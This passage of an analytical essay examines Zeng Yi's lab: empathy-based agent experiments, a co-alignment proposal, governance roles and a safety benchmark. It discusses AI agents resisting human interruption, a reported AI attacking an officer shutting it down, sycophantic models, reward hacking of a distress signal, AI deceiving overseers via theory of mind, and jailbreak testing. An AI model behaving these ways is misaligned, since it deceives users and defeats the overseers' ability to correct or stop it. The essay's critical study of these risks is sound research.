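In the main experiment, the agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 10 for reaching its own goal. At a random moment a second agent gets into trouble, and the first can help only by going to a different place. If the detour adds six steps, the agent loses 6 points, so helping is worthwhile if the relief is worth 15 points but not if it is worth 4.

The researchers could set the agent's level of empathy by adding inhibitory connections to the emotion neurons. The trained agent helped in ten out of ten episodes at 95% empathy, five to nine at 70%, three to six at 45%, and none at 10%. Agents with the highest levels turned back to help even when they were close to their own goal.

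Feifei Zhao and colleagues present this as a duty, "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress", and place it in deontology, the school of ethics based on duties. But the formula is a sum, so a large enough penalty for helping would always outweigh the reward. At middling levels of empathy, help became much rarer as the distance grew, while at the highest levels distance made almost no difference because the empathic reward was so large. The apparent duty is the effect of a large coefficient that the researchers chose.

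They also point out that more empathic agents had a stronger preference for altruism, as more empathic people do in psychological experiments. They define this preference as the empathic reward's share of the total, DA / (DA + R_self-task). Since more empathy produces a larger DA, the correlation follows from the definition. Their finding that the agent began to help once the share passed 0.473 is more informative. If R_self-task is the 10 points for the goal, the empathic reward at that threshold was about 9.

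A bigger worry is that the agent's relief, which serves as its reward, comes when the other agent turns from red to green, so anything that changed the color would be rewarded as much as a rescue. The agent had no such shortcut in the grid, but a more capable system in the real world would have many, such as hiding the signs of distress or looking away.

The researchers did test the reverse problem, distress that isn't real, by pairing the 95% agent with one that faked distress half the time. Over ten trials the 95% agent made 124 real rescues and 63 pointless ones, and it reached its own goal only four times. The researchers then added perspective taking, so that the agent also checked whether the other's surroundings were dangerous. The pointless rescues stopped, and it reached its goal in all ten trials. This is the best evidence in the program that the kind of cognitive empathy Zhao models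 contributes to safe behavior, since it kept an altruistic agent from being exploited. The researchers concede that the deception was crude. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from outside the lab, addresses the same weakness with agents that adjust their generosity to the relationships they have learned.

In a second task, three agents shared a field with ten snowdrifts. Clearing one gave every agent 6 points but took 4 from the agent that cleared it. Fully empathic agents cleared 8.5 on average, against 6.7 for the best rival method and 4.3 for DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no social motive. Agents with the lab's model and no empathy cleared only 0.3.

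Clearing a drift leaves an agent 2 points better off even if nobody else helps, so a selfish agent that learned well would clear some of them. The near-total failure of the lab's agents without empathy therefore looks partly like poor learning, and DQN is the fairer comparison. Empathy didn't end free-riding, since agents at 75% cleared less when their partner was at 100% and left more of the work to it.

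The team also tried the model on two small humanoid robots. When a person bent one robot's arm, the other called out "Stop it!" The second robot was responding to the first one's joint signals, which the researchers fed directly into its network, and not to the sight of the injury.

### Smashing the vat

A related experiment separates motive from behavior more clearly. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, based its setting on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. They put an agent on a grid with vats, some with a person trapped inside. The environment rewards the agent only for reaching its goal quickly. The researchers add a penalty for side effects, such as broken vats, and an empathy reward. For the empathy reward, the agent takes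 the other's perspective and judges how bad that position is from its own experience, which can include being stuck in a vat.

They then trained agents with different combinations of these terms. The table shows how often each agent rescued the person.

| Rewards used in training | Vat on the agent's route | Vat off the route |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Task and side-effect penalty | 0.3% | 0.0% |
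| Task and empathy | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.8% |

When the vat is in its way, the agent with only its task to do smashes it as a shortcut, which rescues someone. When the vat is out of its way, the agent never rescues anyone. An observer who saw only the first layout would have credited the agent with altruism, which is a good reason to distrust single demonstrations, including the lab's.

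The empathy reward, which the researchers added, clearly makes the difference. Tong and colleagues say the agent also avoids needless damage. This is true in layouts with nobody to save, but in the hardest rescue layout, fewer vats survived with the side-effect penalty (52%) than without it (56%).

### Co-alignment

The lab's "super co-alignment" proposal of April 2025, revised that June, combines intrinsic values of this kind with external oversight.

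Oversight consists of fixed red lines, automated tests that find and explain an AI's misaligned values, and humans who make the final decisions. The intrinsic part is the progression from a sense of self to empathy and then to moral intuition. For example, a rule might require an AI to keep people safe, and the intrinsic part would let it recognize whether they are safe and why that matters.

Zeng and colleagues don't think either human oversight or an AI's own moral sense is enough by itself. Overseers can't reliably check a system much smarter than they are, and a system that follows rules without understanding them will fail in situations the rules don't cover. But an AI left to its own sense of justice may settle a moral dilemma in a way that people would reject. They admit that theory of mind can help an AI deceive, and cite evidence that language models can already induce false beliefs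 in other agents. They propose instilling empathy early, while people can still control the AI, much as parents teach a child.

But the two safeguards can fail together. An AI with a strong theory of mind and weak empathy would be best able to fool its overseers, and the lab has made more progress on theory of mind than on empathy. ToCM can learn to win small StarCraft battles, while the affective empathy model handles simple tasks involving colored squares and snowdrifts.

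Co-alignment raises another difficulty. Zeng and colleagues argue that a superintelligence has no reason to keep conventional human values, so humans and AI should develop new ones together, and human values will have to change too. If the AI helps write the standard by which people judge it, they may not be able to tell moral progress from manipulation. Zeng and colleagues offer no test for this. They accept that nothing guarantees harmony, and they write that the whole effort fails if either side fails.

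In a November 2025 lecture, reported in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, Zeng asked whether people who fear superintelligence had ever thought of protecting ants, over which they have overwhelming power. Most haven't, even though humans have everything the lab wants to build, including selves, theory of mind and affective empathy. Human empathy tends to stop at those who resemble us, and a superintelligence might not see people as similar to itself.

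Xia Yonghong (2025), a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, starts from premises close to the lab's and arrives at a similar worry. He thinks that AI will need to generate its own values from experience, because designers can't write down everything that human values involve. But he warns that such values could be hostile to people. His remedy, "value symbiosis", requires that humans and machines benefit from each other's survival and recognize each other's values. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, objects to the goal of making AI share human values. He says it may be "a suicidal mistake", according to *What's left for us after AI?* (Bertrand, 2026).

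### Whether AI needs a self at all

Recent progress in AI counts against the lab's claim that general intelligence requires a self. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on AI as an alien kind of mind. According to Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), he attributes the field's progress mainly to more computing power, though many had expected it to require a theory that copied the human mind. The resulting systems write difficult programs and overturn mathematical conjectures without first being given a bodily self. If these systems do this without true understanding, as the lab can still maintain, then understanding in the lab's sense isn't what limits what machines can do.

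Pachocki's essay gives the lab more support on safety. He says no laboratory has solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems. A method that made them care about people would be very valuable, whether or not caring is necessary for intelligence.

Some evidence also suggests that how a model represents itself affects its values. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that steering language models toward claiming to be conscious moved their answers about values, religion, freedom and feelings closer to people's. That fits the lab's hunch. But the steered models also seemed inclined to attribute minds to chatbots, a bias toward their own kind, and a model may claim to be conscious without being so.

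Zeng's view of where an AI's self would come from has shifted a little. BriSe AI treats the self as something designers have to build. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng says that a superintelligence may develop self-awareness, and that ideally it would also develop empathy and altruism on its own. Designers can leave out a self that has to be built. If one emerges anyway, the case for shaping it early is much stronger, but BORN's architecture isn't needed to produce it.

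Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* that developers should avoid AI that even seems conscious, because people would come to believe it is conscious and campaign for its rights. The lab's co-alignment paper, by contrast, expects a superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and proposes that people respect its privacy.

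In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own, so its safety wouldn't depend on good motives. The co-alignment paper doesn't consider this option. Zeng comes closest to a reply in the China Daily interview, where he describes superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop autonomous consciousness. That definition rules out a superintelligence without a self, but he gives no evidence that a very capable machine would have to fit it.

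## The lab's ties to Zeng Yi's ethics and governance work

Zeng Yi argues for self-aware AI as the head of a laboratory, and he has also spent years helping to write rules for AI. BrainCog's *Yi Zeng* lists him as director of the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab and founding director of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, both part of the Institute of Automation.

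Shared staff and publicity are weak evidence that the lab's research influences governance. One person can hold two jobs without either affecting the other, and a governance center can publicize a paper without using it. The tie would be much stronger if the research had changed a rule or a safety test. The lab's staff have built a safety test, but there is no evidence that Zhao's models were used in it or in any rule.

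### Zeng's offices

Zeng's early governance work includes the Beijing AI Principles, a set of guidelines for developing, using and governing AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, published them on 25 May 2019. Zeng led the team behind them, according to *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*, an encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Another BrainCog profile lists Zeng as founding director of BAAI's center for AI ethics and sustainable development.

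Many appointments followed. Most of the start years below come from Zeng's own list of his roles, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. The last three positions come from Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*.

| Body | Zeng's role | Its work |
|---|---|---|
| National AI governance committee, Ministry of Science and Technology | Member since 2019 | Helps shape China's AI policy |
| World Health Organization expert group on AI in health | Expert since 2019 | Advises on ethics and governance |
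| UNESCO ad hoc expert group on AI ethics | Expert since 2020 | Drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |
| UNESCO high-level expert group | Expert since 2022 | Advises on putting the recommendation into practice |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Member from 2023 | Advised the Secretary-General on international governance |
| World Internet Conference committee on AI | Co-chair since 2024 | Works on international AI governance |
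| Center for Long-term AI | Founding director | Studies existential risk and coexistence with AI |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Founding dean | Evaluates AI models and develops safeguards |
| Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment | Director | Researches AI safety and alignment |

A post listed with a start year and no end year may have ended. UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021, and the UN advisory body delivered its final report in September 2024. One of that body's proposals led to the UN's new scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations Information Center's *Leila Minkara*. The panel's 40 members began three-year terms in February 2026. Zeng doesn't appear to be one of them, since Fudan University's *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names Song Haitao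 and Wang Jian as the Chinese candidates.

The recent evidence for his post at Beijing-AISI is firmer. The Institute for AI International Governance reported in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) that he spoke as Beijing-AISI's president at a meeting on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026.

Beijing-AISI is a municipal agency, though its name sounds national. The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it, according to the Liu Chao Lab, a partner group at Beijing Normal University. Beijing-AISI describes its work as risk monitoring, evaluation, safeguards, ethics and governance, and says it is also building "Safe AI Foundational Models".

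China's national counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is a different body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, count Zeng among the notable figures who built it. He had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and that September he showed a slide at the UN about a planned national research network. Several groups seemed to be competing for the role of national counterpart. The association launched in Paris in February 2025 and brought together existing institutions, with Tsinghua University at its center. Zeng is therefore influential in Chinese AI safety, but he is one of several leading figures and doesn't speak for the government.

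### What he has argued for

In July 2023 Zeng briefed the UN Security Council and warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction. (Singer and colleagues misdate the meeting to October in a note.) He also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Zeng states his position on human control most bluntly in his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*: "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control". The slides are undated but mention the Chinese AI Safety Network, so they are probably from June 2024 or later. Zeng wants red lines for people as well as AI. One of his examples is a person who controlled three aircraft at once through a brain-computer interface, and he asks whether human control could itself bring catastrophe.

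On long-term coexistence, the slides state that "Alignment with human values are not enough" and that human values must adapt too. Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun had drafted principles for such coexistence in 2023. As Zeng and colleagues summarize them, people should show empathy and should respect an AI's privacy, advanced AI should be altruistic and accept constraint mechanisms, and each should respect the other's rights and autonomy.

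Respecting an AI's autonomy is hard to reconcile with keeping it under human control. Zeng and colleagues reduce this conflict by applying the principles only to AI that has reached general intelligence or superintelligence. But such AI would also be the hardest to control, and a mistake about whether it deserved autonomy would do the most harm.

Zeng's statements on international cooperation are more practical. In his November 2025 lecture at Yenching Academy, he called the UN the only legitimate institution that represents all countries fairly, and said it should coordinate other efforts without replacing them. "Global AI governance is at risk of failure," he said, and he recommended agreeing on specific solutions, such as technical standards for privacy, instead of pursuing a single system of governance. He also wanted countries to store their own data and get help building their own AI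 capacity, partly because language models are trained mostly on English text.

He said there that he knew of a real military case in which an AI, under orders to eliminate targets at all costs, tried to attack an officer who was shutting the process down. The academy's account gives no place or date for the case. His story closely resembles one that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and later described as a thought experiment. If it came from the colonel's story, it isn't evidence of what a real system did.

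Later in November 2025, the Liu Chao Lab reported that Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had chaired the launch of an international research network on AI development and governance. At the Capitol Hill meeting, which Senator Bernie Sanders chaired, Zeng joined Chinese and American scholars in warning of existential risk and calling for more cooperation.

### Shared people, money and publicity

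Enmeng Lu is the clearest personal link between Zhao's work and Zeng's governance work. He is the second author of Zhao's 2022 article and, according to its contribution statement, helped define the problem with Zeng. He is also a research fellow at Zeng's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, according to its *Team* page, and a co-author of the coexistence principles. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists Lu and Zeng among its leads or contributors.

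This is the best sign that governance concerns influenced Zhao's research. The lab's earlier Brain-ToM model was mainly meant to explain how theory of mind works in the brain. The 2022 article applied that work to preventing accidents, and two of the people who defined its problem also worked on AI ethics. This overlap doesn't prove that the ethics work suggested the problem, since Lu and Zeng had also worked on Brain-ToM.

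The center's undated team page lists Zhuoya Zhao as a student fellow and Dongcheng Zhao, one of the main developers of BrainCog, as a research fellow. BrainCog's *Dongcheng Zhao* also lists a post for him at the superalignment laboratory. The Institute of Automation leads that laboratory too, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to the Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

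The funding overlaps in places. Zhao and colleagues received support from three national funding programs and from BAAI, where Zeng had founded an ethics center. BAAI is a large funder that supports many kinds of AI research, so its grant is weak evidence of a tie to governance work. Later, the same Beijing science and technology grant supported both the co-alignment paper and the lab's new safety benchmark, which is a more specific overlap.

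The ethics center also publicized Zhao's work in an April 2022 notice, *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others*, which credits the article to Zeng's "interdisciplinary team on Brain-inspired AI and AI Ethics" and calls it "an effort towards achieving Brain-inspired Ethical AI". Most of the rest of the notice is the article's abstract, which mentions safety risks but not ethics. The article mentions ethical theories only as a direction for future work. The notice therefore shows how Zeng's team wanted readers to see the model, but it doesn't mention any policy that used it.

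Zeng uses the lab's research in governance talks. His red-lines slides present the robot mirror test, the rubber hand experiment, Brain-ToM and a model of robot pain as steps toward moral AI, but they don't include Zhao's 2022 model.

### From the lab to a safety test

Zhao's article appeared in April 2022, so it can't have shaped the earlier ethics documents. The Beijing AI Principles came out in 2019. In 2021, the national committee on which Zeng sits published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control, and UNESCO adopted its recommendation.

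The lab's clearest contribution to governance is *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026), a benchmark that tested 22 language models on risks ranging from privacy violations to self-replication. Of the 21 authors, 18 list BrainCog Lab as an affiliation, and 17 of those also list Beijing-AISI. The two lead authors, Haibo Tong and Feifei Zhao, also led the lab's experiments on altruism. Zeng and Lu are co-authors. The bureau that supervises Beijing-AISI helped pay for the benchmark.

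Most of the tests send a model a risky request and have a second model, usually GPT-4o, judge whether the answer breaks a safety rule. The score is the percentage of answers that do. In the tests on eight industries and public services, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale broke the rules in 19% of cases, and in 39% when the researchers added standard "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero both times. The scores without jailbreaks differ in steps of 3.33 points, which implies about 30 requests per sector, so small differences between models in a single sector mean little.

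Hidden behavior needs a different method. To test for flattery, the researchers ask a factual question, then repeat it with a line saying the user believes a wrong answer. A model that changes a correct answer to agree is pleasing the user at the expense of the truth. This comes close to Zhao's subject because the imagined user holds a false belief, but the test measures whether the model's answer changes to match that belief, and a model could do well without representing the user's mind at all.

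The benchmark also applies Zeng's views on human control. One of its categories covers whether people can safely interrupt an AI. Tong and colleagues report that models acting as agents tended to fixate on their goals and disregard commands from people trying to intervene. The researchers recommend mandatory safety thresholds and a global early-warning system for AI risks.

The lab's staff contributed to AI evaluation with this benchmark, but its methods come from mainstream AI safety research, not from spiking networks. Zhao is not an author, and the reference list contains none of her papers. Tong and colleagues don't report that any regulator has adopted the benchmark, so its effect on regulation is still only proposed.

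### Zhao's own views

Zhao says nothing about red lines, treaties or rights for AI on her lab page, in her 2022 article or on the ethics center's pages. She isn't an author of the co-alignment paper either. Her fellowship associates her with the center, but we can't infer from it whether she agrees with the center's director.

Zhao comes closest to a policy view in the 2022 article, which says researchers need to explore the safety risks of AI technologies before people use them widely. She wrote it with four others, including Zeng and Lu, so the position isn't hers alone. *Zhuoya Zhao* also describes the goal of building a "brain" for "future intelligent living machines", but a BrainCog page about Zeng has the same sentence. It looks like standard lab text, so it is poor evidence of her own views.

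### Does a self-aware AI fit his calls for caution?

Zeng warns that AI could end humanity, yet his stated long-term goal is to create conscious artificial beings "with or beyond human-level intelligence". The benchmark paper he co-wrote criticizes the field for still racing to build general AI and superintelligence, though general AI is also his own lab's ultimate aim.

The tension is clearest on a slide about AI that can evolve by itself. Zeng warns that such a system might change its goals, exploit human limitations, or deceive and destroy people without their noticing. On the same slide, he presents the lab's own evolving spiking network as near-term progress. That network only searches for better circuit designs, which is far from the danger he describes, but he doesn't say at what point such research should stop.

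His answer is co-alignment, in which people build a self and empathy into AI while they can still control it. Zeng and colleagues support this by comparing people to gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans. They argue that gorillas had no way to shape human behavior, but people can still shape a superintelligence and have a duty to do so.

This is a reasonable argument for working on an AI's motives if superintelligence is coming anyway, but a much weaker one for helping to bring it about. Gorillas would have been safer if humans had never appeared, and people still have some choice about what they build. The answer also depends on knowing when people are about to lose control, and neither the slides nor the co-alignment paper sets a test that BORN must pass before the lab makes it more capable. *ForesightSafety Bench* could be a starting point, but it would need new tests for a machine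 with a self, including one that checks whether its empathy persists when helping people conflicts with its own survival.
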